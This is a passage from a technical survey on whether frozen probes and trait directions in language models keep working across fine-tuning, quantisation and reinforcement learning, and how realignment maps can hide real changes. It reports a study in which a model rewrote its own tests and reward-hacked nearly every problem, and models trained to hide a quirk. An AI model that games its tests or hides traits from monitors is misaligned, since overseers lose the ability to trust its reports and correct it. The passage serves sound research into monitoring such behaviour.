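A rising score along a frozen direction is evidence of a growing trait only if the direction still measures that trait at the later checkpoint. The most direct tests use probes for properties of a prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. Training the model doesn't change the prompt or its correct label, so if a frozen probe becomes less accurate, the model's activations must have changed. In some of these tests, probes lost almost no accuracy after heavy retraining, but in others they lost a lot after only light fine-tuning.

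### Frozen probes after quantisation and fine-tuning

In June 2026, Duan published a benchmark of frozen probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It covers four kinds of probe:

- Harmfulness probes separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
- High-stakes probes separate high-stakes from low-stakes situations, using synthetic prompts on matched topics.
- Privacy probes detect personal information in a text.
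- Refusal probes separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound dangerous, using XSTest. Despite the name, their labels describe the prompt, not whether the model refuses it.

Duan fitted each probe to the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at six layers and on five random subsets of the training prompts, then applied twelve updates to the models. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer resources to run. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one each on general instructions, safety data and examples of removing personal information from text. Another three merged these fine-tunes into the weights. The last was a fine-tune on safety data with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on top of a 4-bit model. Three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer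 and subset.

Quantisation did little harm to the probes. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of the 840 quantised cases, and no probe ended below 0.70. After LoRA fine-tuning, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and ended below 0.70 in 14%. Merging the fine-tunes into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the weight change, not from how the software applies it. QLoRA did the most damage, with the AUC falling by at least 0.05 in 54% of cases.

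The kinds of probe also differed greatly. This table combines all twelve updates.

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Quantisation accounts for only 16 of the 768 large falls, so these figures understate the effect of fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned models alone, AUC fell by at least 0.05 for at least 82% of privacy probes but at most 12% of refusal probes.

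Part of this contrast comes from the measure, because the same fall reflects a larger loss of separation between the classes when a probe starts near 1. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that falls from 0.993 to 0.943 loses 35% of that separation, while one that falls from 0.848 to 0.798 loses only 19%. Converted in the same way, the median changes are losses of about 31% for privacy and 8% for refusal, so privacy probes are still clearly more fragile.

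Duan suggests that fine details such as telephone numbers may occupy directions along which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning shifts these directions more easily than those for broad concepts such as harm. Some of the fine-tunes also retrained how the models handle personal information, but this can't fully explain the decline in the privacy probes. They lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC under each of three fine-tunes that Duan examined more closely, only one of which was aimed at privacy.

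Across 42 cases, new probes fitted to the updated activations regained a median of 98.1% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost. If a frozen probe had dropped from 0.85 to 0.75, for example, a new probe with that recovery would reach 0.848. The two classes are therefore still separable after fine-tuning, and the frozen probe fails mainly because it uses the wrong direction. However, the new probe may not rely on the same property as the old one, since it may use the wording of the prompts, which is the same at every checkpoint.

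A developer can partly predict which probes will fail. Duan trained predictors on information available before the updated model is tested, such as the layer, the kind of update and the shape of the original activations. For a family of updates excluded from training, the predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. The predictions are accurate enough to help decide which probes to check first, but not to replace the checks.

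### How much accuracy a rotation should cost

In October 2026, Tsatsos tested whether probes trained on a base model still work on models derived from it. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with the stronger model R1. The probes classified XSTest prompts as safe or unsafe, and each was tested on types of prompt it had not seen in training.

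The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models, but the frozen probes' performance hardly declined. Their AUCs started at 0.878 to 0.931 and changed by −0.011 to +0.010 in the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 in the chat models. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts, the AUCs changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

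These changes are small because two larger effects partly cancel. Safe and unsafe prompts were easier to separate in every successor than in its base model, which raised the frozen probes' scores, while rotation lowered them. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, the frozen probe's AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.926, but a refitted probe reached 0.951. Across all eight successors, the frozen probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 below the refitted one.

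The cosine rule mentioned earlier predicts how much a rotation should cost, and it follows from simple geometry. Suppose the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. Let D be the distance between their centres and u the unit vector from one centre to the other. A probe that scores prompts along a unit vector w sees the centres D(u·w) = D cos θ apart, where θ is the angle between u and w. Because the clouds are round, their spread along w is still σ. The separation, in standard deviations, is therefore

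s = D cos θ / σ

The best probe points along u and gets a separation of D/σ. A frozen probe at an angle θ to u keeps the share

(D cos θ / σ) / (D / σ) = cos θ

To convert a separation into an AUC, take one unsafe and one safe prompt at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of sσ and a standard deviation of σ√2, so the chance that the unsafe prompt scores higher is

AUC = Φ(s/√2)

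where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

The rule underestimated how well a frozen probe would work on the distilled version of Qwen 2.5 Math 7B. The safety direction had rotated by 34.9 degrees, and cos 34.9° is 0.82, so the rule predicts that a frozen probe would keep 82% of a refitted probe's separation. The refitted probe had an AUC of 0.881, which corresponds to a separation of 1.67, so the predicted separation for the frozen probe was 1.37, or an AUC of 0.83. Its actual AUC was 0.875, which corresponds to 98% of the refitted probe's separation. In the other three distilled models, frozen probes kept 88 to 95%, where the rule predicted 82 to 86%.

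Real clouds are probably not round, which could explain the difference. When the direction rotates towards an axis along which both classes are widely spread, a frozen probe still separates them almost as well as the best probe for the successor. Suppose the centres differ by (2, 0) in the base model and by (2, 1.4) in the successor, a rotation of 35 degrees. If the standard deviation is 1 along both axes, the best probe gets a separation of √(2² + 1.4²) = 2.44. A frozen probe that uses only the first coordinate gets 2, or 82% of that, as the rule predicts. But if the standard deviation along the second axis is 4, the difference along that axis barely helps classification. The best probe then gets only √(2² + 0.35²) = 2.03, and the frozen probe keeps 98.5% of it.

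Tsatsos offers a similar explanation, that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output, but treats the pattern as exploratory. The pattern rests on four distilled models, and in the chat models the probes kept more than the rule predicted in two cases and less in the other two. The refitted probes may also not be the best possible, because each learned from fewer than 450 prompts with thousands of coordinates. If so, the shares that the frozen probes kept are overestimates. Either way, the angle predicted the loss of accuracy poorly.

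### Stability under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning sometimes leaves activations almost unchanged. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. The activations for each prompt had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 in the distilled models. The frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos dropped these models from the study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model's activations change.

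Wu and Tang's experiments are more informative because behaviour did change. After 200 training steps in which Phi-4-mini could rewrite its own tests, it hacked 99.9% of the problems in a later evaluation. The researchers then used the same sentences as before training to re-extract the directions for shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness. Each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, in runs that allowed hacking and in runs that did not. The shortcut score rose with hacking while the direction barely changed, which is close to what a monitor needs.

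*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports a larger loss. Each prompt assigns a one-word task to each of several names, adds unrelated filler, and then asks for the task of one name. A probe picks that task from 25 candidates, using the activation at the last token of the question. As Olmo 3 7B was trained with reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, dropping at every successive checkpoint. The accuracy of a refitted probe fell only to 79.2%.

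Refitting therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy, compared with nearly all of it in Duan's benchmark. The rest of the loss may reflect real forgetting, because the model's own recall with ten names in the prompt also fell, from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps. But the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend in another of the researchers' measurements, so the evidence for a loss of information is mixed.

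The two results are less contradictory than they look. A cosine of 0.99 allows a rotation of up to 8 degrees, which by the cosine rule should reduce the separation by only 1%. Accuracy among 25 candidates is more sensitive, since a common offset in the activations can raise one candidate's score above another's even if no direction has rotated. The properties differ too, since a readiness to take shortcuts is a general concept that the model had before training, whereas the link between a name and a task exists only within one prompt. The Olmo run was also much longer and began from a pretrained model instead of a chat model.

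Wu and Tang's cosines may also make the directions look more stable than they are, because the researchers compared raw differences of means without rescaling the coordinates. In the largest distilled model that Tsatsos tested, rescaling lowered the average cosine from 0.976 (an angle of 13 degrees) to 0.861 (31 degrees). A gap that large is unlikely in Wu and Tang's results, because the activations in the preliminary reinforcement learning run were nearly identical, but rescaling would settle the question.

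### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they separate, which tokens they use and what they measure. The last column shows whether each result concerns the ranking of scores within a checkpoint or their level across checkpoints.

| Study | What the probe or direction separates | Tokens used | Measure | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Four properties of a prompt | Last token of the chat prompt | AUC | Ranking |
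| Tsatsos | Safe and unsafe prompts | Average of the last eight tokens, without a chat template | AUC, and share flagged at a fixed threshold | Ranking and level |
| Shire and Kim | Harmful and harmless requests | Average of the prompt's or user's tokens | AUC, and errors at a fixed threshold | Ranking and level |
| Wu and Tang | Sentences with and without a concept | Last token | Cosine | Rotation only |
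| Ravulapalli and Chadha | 25 possible tasks | Last token of the question | Accuracy | A mixture of ranking and level |

Much of the apparent disagreement between Duan's benchmark and Tsatsos's study comes from Duan's probes for properties other than refusal, especially privacy. The refusal probes in both studies use the same collection of prompts, and both sets were stable.

It doesn't explain the results for harmfulness. Duan used prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, as did Shire and Kim. At least half of Duan's harmfulness probes lost 0.05 or more after fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim's probes on the same dataset changed by no more than 0.005 at their chosen layers. LoRA isn't an obvious explanation either. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B nine times with LoRA at rank 16, the rank that Duan used, and none of these runs made a probe stale by Duan's criteria.

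Layer choice probably accounts for only part of this gap. Duan counted results at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim chose the layer where each probe worked best on the old checkpoint. But when Shire and Kim tested every second layer, only 2 of 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer met Duan's criteria for a large loss. Weakening the regularisation, which discourages large probe weights, also had some effect, raising the largest loss at any layer from 0.106 to 0.157. However, Tsatsos used the weaker setting and found little loss.

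The choice of token is a more likely explanation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and swapped activations between checkpoints from different stages of training. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the tokens after the text transferred the effect of post-training on the answers, but swapping them at the tokens of the text itself did not. If post-training mostly changes how a model prepares its answer, it will affect a probe at the end of a chat prompt more than one that averages over the user's words. When Duan moved probes from the prompt to the model's response in 12 cases, the typical loss grew from 0.030 to 0.082, which fits this explanation. Repeating Duan's benchmark with averaged tokens would test it directly.

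The size of an update matters at the extremes, since a probe will still work if the model hasn't changed, but otherwise it only weakly predicts whether a probe will keep working. Tsatsos's probes worked nearly as well after distillation on 800,000 samples, while many of Duan's no longer worked well after much smaller fine-tunes.

Some probes remain useful across most of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict how well a model would do on benchmark tasks. A probe trained at step 200,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining had an AUC of about 0.75 on the last checkpoint, and one trained at step 400,000 of Apertus had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. These probes may partly measure how difficult a question is, which would help them on any checkpoint, so their success is weak evidence that a direction for a value would last as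 long.

### Good ranking with a misplaced threshold

The misplaced threshold that Shire and Kim found for Mistral 7B was one of many. In their 18 comparisons between public checkpoints, the false positive rate at the old threshold at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, yet the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. In about 103 of the 156 combinations from their first set of updates, the false positive rate doubled or halved. A check based on AUC alone caught only two of these cases.

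The errors can go in either direction. The probe detected 73.8% of harmful requests on version 0.1 of Mistral 7B Instruct but 36.5% on version 0.2, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Tsatsos found a similar problem at the probes' default threshold. The probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38 to 68% on the distilled models. The AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042 in those models, so the increase comes from a shift in the overall level of the probes' scores.

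Late stages of post-training may disturb the level less than early ones. Shire and Kim followed the open models OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 from supervised fine-tuning through the later stages, and at each step the false positive rate was between 0.78 and 1.06 times its previous value. The rate rose nearly sixfold from the pretrained OLMo 2 to its supervised fine-tune, although the prompt format also changed. They cite a concurrent study of Olmo 3 and Apertus that also found smaller threshold shifts when the starting checkpoint had already been post-trained. This is another reason to extract a direction from the checkpoint where a fine-tuning run begins.

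### When the model's own beliefs or personality change

When a probe measures a model's own belief or trait, a change in its scores may mean that the probe has failed or that the belief or trait has changed.

In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about an AI with a quirk, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated fictional and invented things as real. To measure this in the models' internal representations, they fitted a truth probe to the original model using 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied the probe unchanged to statements such as "E exists in the real world", where E names a real, fictional or invented thing, so it measures whether the model represents a statement as true rather than what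 it believes about animal welfare.

The table gives the results for Qwen3 14B with the animal welfare quirk. The second column gives the probe's results on unrelated facts, and these results should stay high if the probe still works.

| Model | AUC on unrelated facts | AUC, real against fictional or invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 1.000 | 0.844 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.984 | 0.618 |
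| Then trained to hide the quirk, by a preference method | 0.983 | 0.692 |
| Or trained to hide it, by supervised fine-tuning | 0.993 | 0.905 |
| Documents learned by the base model, with the weight change added to the chat model | 0.993 | 0.723 |

The probe still separated true from false statements about ordinary facts, so the fall from 0.844 to 0.618 probably reflects a change in what the model represents as real. The model's answers support this, since the probability it gave to invented things being real, averaged over four quirks, rose from about 6% to 60%.

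However, the check on unrelated facts is lenient. The original model's perfect score matches the probe's score on its own training statements, while the probe's AUC on subjects left out of training averaged 0.947. The AUC on unrelated facts also fell further, from 0.966 to 0.873, when a system prompt told the model that it was the AI described in the documents. Part of the fall in the last column may therefore come from a less accurate probe.

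The probe's average scores also don't match the model's answers. In its answers after training, the model still gave real things about a 91% probability of being real, and it gave invented things a much higher probability than before. The probe's average probability for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while its average for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%. An offset that lowered every probe score would explain the mismatch. The probe detected that the distinction between real and invented things had weakened, but its scores wrongly suggested that the model had mainly come to doubt real things.

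In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped directions for standard personality traits and for behaviours such as evil and sycophancy. They report that the geometry of these directions is "highly stable" between aligned models and misaligned fine-tunes. Vectors extracted from the chat model before harmful fine-tuning could still control misalignment afterwards.

This is encouraging for steering but is weaker evidence about measurement. If training rotated all the personality directions together by 40 degrees, the angles between them would stay the same, but each frozen direction would be off by 40 degrees. Ablating directions such as the evil vector also pushed misalignment above 40%, while amplifying them reduced it to less than 3%, which is the opposite of what the vector's name suggests. A higher evil score might therefore accompany safer behaviour, even if the direction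 had not moved.

Researchers could test whether a given persona score means the same thing across checkpoints by fine-tuning one model in several ways and finding checkpoints with the same measured behaviour, such as flattering the user in 20% of answers. If a frozen sycophancy direction measures the trait on a constant scale, its scores on a fixed set of prompts should be about equal at all of these checkpoints. None of these studies made that comparison.

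## Putting checkpoints into common coordinates

When a frozen probe fails on a later checkpoint, the model often still represents the distinction the probe was trained to detect, but along a different direction. Researchers have three main ways to make scores comparable. They can re-extract the direction at each checkpoint, convert the later checkpoint's activations into the earlier one's coordinates, or describe all the checkpoints with one dictionary of features. Each method assumes that something stayed the same during training. If it didn't, the method can hide a real change in a trait or show one that didn't happen.

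### Extracting the direction again

The simplest method, repeating the original recipe at every checkpoint, assumes that the recipe isolates the same trait each time.

Suppose a developer contrasts system prompts that tell a model to be cruel with prompts that tell it to be kind, and records the activations before the model answers. At first the model obeys both, but after safety training it refuses when told to be cruel. The "cruelty" direction computed from the later checkpoint then points from kindness towards refusal, so a rising score along it could mean that the model has become more cautious. Running every checkpoint on the same prewritten answers would keep the content fixed, but the direction might then represent cruel text rather than a tendency to write it.

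*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared changes in re-extracted concept directions with changes in behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning shifted several directions and brought the contrasting groups closer together, while reinforcement learning largely preserved them. Changes in the directions correlated strongly with changes in behaviour, but not always with the expected sign. The researchers suggest that some directions may encode the absence of a behaviour. A developer who re-extracts a direction therefore needs to check whether it represents the behaviour or its absence, as well as how much it has rotated.

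Re-extraction matters less when training barely rotates the directions. *Capsule Lens* (2026) measured axes for everyday concepts, such as breakfast and police, during 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At a late layer, the final checkpoint's axes had cosines of 0.967 to 0.982 with the original axes, or rotations of 11 to 15 degrees. By the cosine rule, a frozen direction would keep at least about 97% of its separation.

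### Realignment maps

A realignment map uses pairs of activations. The developer runs n texts through both checkpoints and records the activations h₀(xᵢ) and hₖ(xᵢ) for each text xᵢ, at the same layer and token. Least squares then finds the matrix A and the vector b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖A·hₖ(xᵢ) + b − h₀(xᵢ)‖²

For any new text, the developer computes A·hₖ + b and projects it onto the original direction d₀. Since d₀·(A·hₖ) = (Aᵀd₀)·hₖ, this is equivalent to using Aᵀd₀ as the direction at checkpoint k and adding the constant d₀·b to every score. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that any difference between paired activations that the map can undo is only a change of coordinates.

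With 4,096 dimensions, A has 16.8 million entries. Least squares can usually fit up to 4,097 texts exactly, even if the pairs are scrambled, so the developer has to test the map on texts that weren't used to fit it. Ridge regression reduces overfitting by penalizing large entries with the term λ‖A‖². *PRISM* (2026), which transfers steering directions from a smaller model to a larger one, also reduces each model's activations to their main axes of variation before fitting the map.

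A stricter version allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. The developer subtracts each checkpoint's average activation and puts the results in two matrices, X₀ and Xₖ, with one text per row. The task is to minimise

‖XₖQ − X₀‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and *The Global Anchor Method for Quantifying Linguistic Shifts and Domain Adaptation* (2018) gives its exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of XₖᵀX₀ is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. To apply a frozen probe, the developer subtracts the later checkpoint's average activation from each new activation, rotates the result by Q and adds the earlier checkpoint's average. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) builds the same correction into the classifier's offset.

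A map between checkpoints also reflects any mismatch between the paired inputs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared a pretrained Gemma model with its chat version on plain text. The researchers warn that part of the shift may come from the missing chat template, since the chat model normally receives text in one. A map fitted to such pairs would correct for the missing template as well as the effects of training.

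### Repairing stale probes without labels

Duan tested whether realignment could restore accuracy to probes that had lost it after a model update. For each combination of model, update and layer, Duan fitted one map on unlabelled pairs and applied the unchanged probe to the mapped activations. The fitting and test prompts were separate. If realignment failed, the next steps were to recalibrate the scores, then fit a new classifier on a few labels, and finally retrain the probe in full.

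Of the 216 cases, 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so no case required labels. Privacy probes needed repair in 51 of 54 cases, harmfulness probes in 27, high-stakes probes in 24 and refusal probes in 9.

A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. The typical repair did much better than this lenient standard. Realignment brought privacy probes, the most fragile kind, to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861 (0.855 before the update) and harmfulness probes to 0.954 to 0.958 (0.951 before).

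Duan also tried random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs, which matched each activation from the updated model with the wrong text. With either one, the probes performed much worse than they did on unaltered activations. The repair therefore depended on pairing the two models' activations for the same text, and not only on the general form of the transformation.

The experiment does not show which kind of map works best. Shire and Kim point out that Duan does not give the fitting method, so their own tests of repairs include both ridge and rotation-only maps. Duan judges success by AUC, which does not show whether an old alarm threshold works again.

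Duan's labels all describe prompts rather than the model, which is the main limitation for tracking values. If a probe measures the model's own malice and the model has become more malicious, restoring the old scores would be a mistake. Duan's results do not show whether a map can separate such a change from a change of coordinates.

### Maps between different models

Affine maps, which combine a matrix and an offset as above, can also connect separately trained models. This should be harder than connecting two checkpoints from one run. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, connected smaller and larger models from the same family. They fitted a map up, T↑, and a map down, T↓, at the same time. For activations a in the smaller model and c in the larger one, the loss was

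‖T↑(a) − c‖² + ‖T↓(c) − a‖² + α‖T↓(T↑(a)) − a‖² + α‖T↑(T↓(c)) − c‖²

The terms multiplied by α penalise the maps if going up and down again does not return an activation to its starting point.

When activations from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters were mapped into the space of one with 70 million, the smaller model's probe was about as accurate on them as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

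Steering vectors that change the language of an answer transferred between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. In GPT-2 models, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. A map can therefore have a low average error and still transfer a particular trait badly.

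Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, had more success with refusal. They fitted maps between the same two sizes of Gemma on ten million tokens of general text, adding some chat data for the instruction-tuned models. A transferred refusal vector had about the same effect as one extracted from the receiving model, in both directions, although they averaged only 15 samples at each steering strength. They report that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

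Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that its method, which can relate several layers of one model to several of the other, transferred refusal steering much better than the alternatives on three datasets. Researchers also treat the offset b differently. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so b should cancel:

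(A·x + b) − (A·y + b) = A·(x − y)

Chen and colleagues leave b out when they transfer a vector, while Bello and colleagues include it, which adds the same extra vector for every trait.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the set of features it learns. If researchers train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, feature 500 at one checkpoint has no connection with feature 500 at another. SAE-Track, described earlier, deals with this by initializing each dictionary from the previous checkpoint's. Other methods use one dictionary for all checkpoints.

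A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on two or more models at once. In the form that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets out, it combines the activations of both checkpoints on the same text into one list of feature strengths, z, and reconstructs each checkpoint from that list:

z = Top(½(E₀h₀ + Eₖhₖ)), ĥ₀ = D₀z, ĥₖ = Dₖz

The matrices E₀ and Eₖ encode the activations, and Top keeps only the strongest features. Each feature has a vector in D₀ and another in Dₖ. We divide the length of its D₀ vector by the sum of the two lengths. A ratio near 1 indicates that the feature is specific to the earlier checkpoint, a ratio of 0.5 indicates that both checkpoints share it, and a ratio near 0 indicates that it is specific to the later one.

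Because both checkpoints share z, a crosscoder does not directly give a separate trait score for each. If a malice feature becomes stronger with training, the increase has to appear in the feature's vector for the later checkpoint or in other features. Crosscoders are therefore better suited to finding which features appear, persist or vanish. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used them to do this for linguistic features in pretraining, comparing checkpoints such as those at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead follows how each feature's vector changes as a model learns a sequence of tasks.

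Crosscoders can mistake shared features for new ones, and new features for shared ones. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a feature may wrongly appear to be new in a chat model because the crosscoder's training has shrunk its vector for the base model to zero, or because other features have taken over its role there. As a check, the researchers find the multiple of the feature that best explains each model's activations, then divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the standard method finds too many shared features when the two models' activations differ greatly.

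A fixed autoencoder gives every checkpoint its own scores. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one on activations pooled from a small Qwen model and all its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics. They then froze it and measured how each feature's average strength changed across checkpoints. They subtracted the same pooled average from every checkpoint, so a shift common to all the texts stayed in the data.

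Across 13 checkpoints, the changes were gradual and mostly involved about ten features. The largest change grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. Features for arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and new reasoning steps strengthened, while some for problem content weakened. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Much of the measured improvement therefore came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read.

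This dictionary can be trained only once all the checkpoints exist, so it is better suited to investigating a training run afterward than to monitoring it live. A live monitor could use a dictionary trained on the starting model alone, if that dictionary still describes the later checkpoints.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* with six pretrained models and their chat versions. Applying a base model's dictionary to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and applying it to the chat model added another 2 to 3. The base model's features could therefore still describe the chat model fairly well.

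However, the features were active on different tokens. The team selected the 13 to 17% of tokens in each layer on which the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9. On these tokens, the overlap between the two sets of active features was only 0.1 to 0.5, meaning the models shared 18 to 67 of their 100 active features. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly reuses existing features in new contexts. The overlap is probably higher on ordinary tokens, because the team chose tokens with large differences.

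Their study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the base model and in the chat model. Only five features appeared on both lists. A direction built from the chat model's list had a cosine of 0.51 with that model's refusal direction. Ablating the direction built from the chat model's list lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while ablating the one built from the base model's list lowered it only to about 70%. A developer monitoring only the features chosen from the base model would have missed most of the features involved in the chat model's refusals.

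Changes in feature activity can also exaggerate changes in the underlying activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used a frozen dictionary to track the fine-tuning of Gemma 3 1B. At a late layer, the activations before and after training on a language task had a cosine of 0.960, but the feature strengths had a cosine of 0.557. Chopra interprets this as a substantial change that comparing the activations directly does not reveal. Part of the difference between the two cosines may come from the dictionary's thresholds. If the dictionary records a feature only when its strength is above 1.0, a fall from 1.05 to 0.98 is recorded as a fall to zero.

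The kind of training probably affects how long one dictionary remains useful. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning introduced more model-specific features than reinforcement learning did on the same data.

### How realignment can erase a change in values

Suppose the first coordinate of a model's activations measures malice, so that d₀ = (1, 0). At checkpoint 0, four ordinary prompts have activations (1, −1), (1, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1). Their average malice score is 2.

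Further training makes the model more malicious, which adds 2 to every malice score. It also turns the coordinates by 90 degrees, so malice now lies along the second axis. The new activations are (1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, 5) and (−1, 5). The methods give these average scores:

| Method | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint k |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen direction | 2 | 0 |
| Direction extracted again, assuming it finds the new malice axis | 2 | 4 |
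| Least-squares map | 2 | 2 |
| Rotation fitted after subtracting each checkpoint's average | 2 | 2 |
| Rotation fitted without subtracting averages | 2 | 4 |

The least-squares map rotates the coordinates back and subtracts 2 from every malice score. It reproduces the original activations perfectly, as it was fitted to do, but in doing so erases the change the developer wanted to detect.

For any data, least squares with an offset makes the average mapped activation equal the original average on the texts used for fitting. If Nghiem and colleagues had fitted such a map on their 115 neutral prompts and then scored the same prompts, all seven average trait scores would have stayed at zero throughout training, even if the model had become severely misaligned.

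A repair that only moves the threshold can have the same effect. One method Shire and Kim test finds the old threshold's rank among the scores of 1,000 unlabelled prompts and sets the new threshold at the same rank. If used to measure a model's own malice, this method would flag the same share of those prompts at every checkpoint.

Linguists face a similar problem when they compare word vectors from different decades. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) uses a rotation to align the vectors. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) states the assumption that most words have kept their meaning, so a word that still fails to align may have changed. If a shift in a model's character affects every prompt in the same way, there are no unchanged prompts to compare against.

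### Which safeguards have been tested

One precaution is to fit the map only on texts unrelated to values, such as arithmetic problems and recipes, so that it preserves a change in values. *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons* (2019) provides a tested precedent with word vectors, aligning English from the 1900s with English from the 1990s. A rotation fitted on all the words matched "car" with "cab" and "driver" with "stepped". A method that learned to ignore unreliable pairs, which made up 45.5% of the total, matched both words with themselves. *PRISM* also fits its maps on harmless inputs alone, but it does so to transfer interventions between models, not to preserve a change in values.

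A map fitted on neutral texts would preserve a change that appears only in certain situations, such as malice in personal advice, but not an offset that also affects arithmetic and recipes. Fine-tuning on narrow data can produce such an offset. Recipes may also vary so little in malice that ridge regression gives that axis a weight near zero, and the mapped malice scores then barely change whatever the model does. Stories about kind and cruel characters would provide the missing variation, but the change in values might also affect the model's activations on those stories.

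Allowing only rotations is also a partial safeguard. A rotation cannot shrink a trait that has grown or push two groups of texts back together, but the usual procedure still removes any common shift when it subtracts the averages. Fitting without subtracting the averages preserved the whole shift in the example above, partly because the example was symmetrical. In general, a rotation fitted this way may turn too far, because doing so cancels some of the shift. Researchers have tested rotations for aligning word vectors and transferring classifiers, but none of these studies tested whether rotations preserve a known change in a model's values.

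Comparing scores with behaviour has more support. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated frozen trait directions on measured misalignment, and *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* compared behaviour with re-extracted directions. Comparing realigned scores with behaviour remains a proposal. Wu and Tang's checkpoints would be a good place to start, because the models' reward hacking rose sharply. If a map returned the shortcut score to its original level on a model that hacked almost every problem, the map would have removed a real change.

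A developer who has both frozen and refitted scores can report them together with little extra work. Asif and Amiri already report rotation as well as displacement along the original refusal directions, and Ravulapalli and Chadha report frozen and refitted probes. In the malice example, the frozen score falls by 2, the re-extracted score rises by 2 and the realigned score does not move. The developer cannot tell from this disagreement which score is right, but it is a good reason to test the model's behaviour. Using such disagreements as an alarm is still only a proposal, with no measured error rates.

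Another untested proposal is to check a map by adding a known change to the activations and measuring how much of it the map removes. The developer could add 2 units along the trait direction to the later checkpoint's activations on prompts about values, leave the neutral prompts alone, and fit the map on both. If only 0.3 units remained after mapping, the map would have removed 85% of the change. Adding the change on every prompt instead would show how much of a general shift in character the map would remove.

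## When behaviour and the tracked direction come apart

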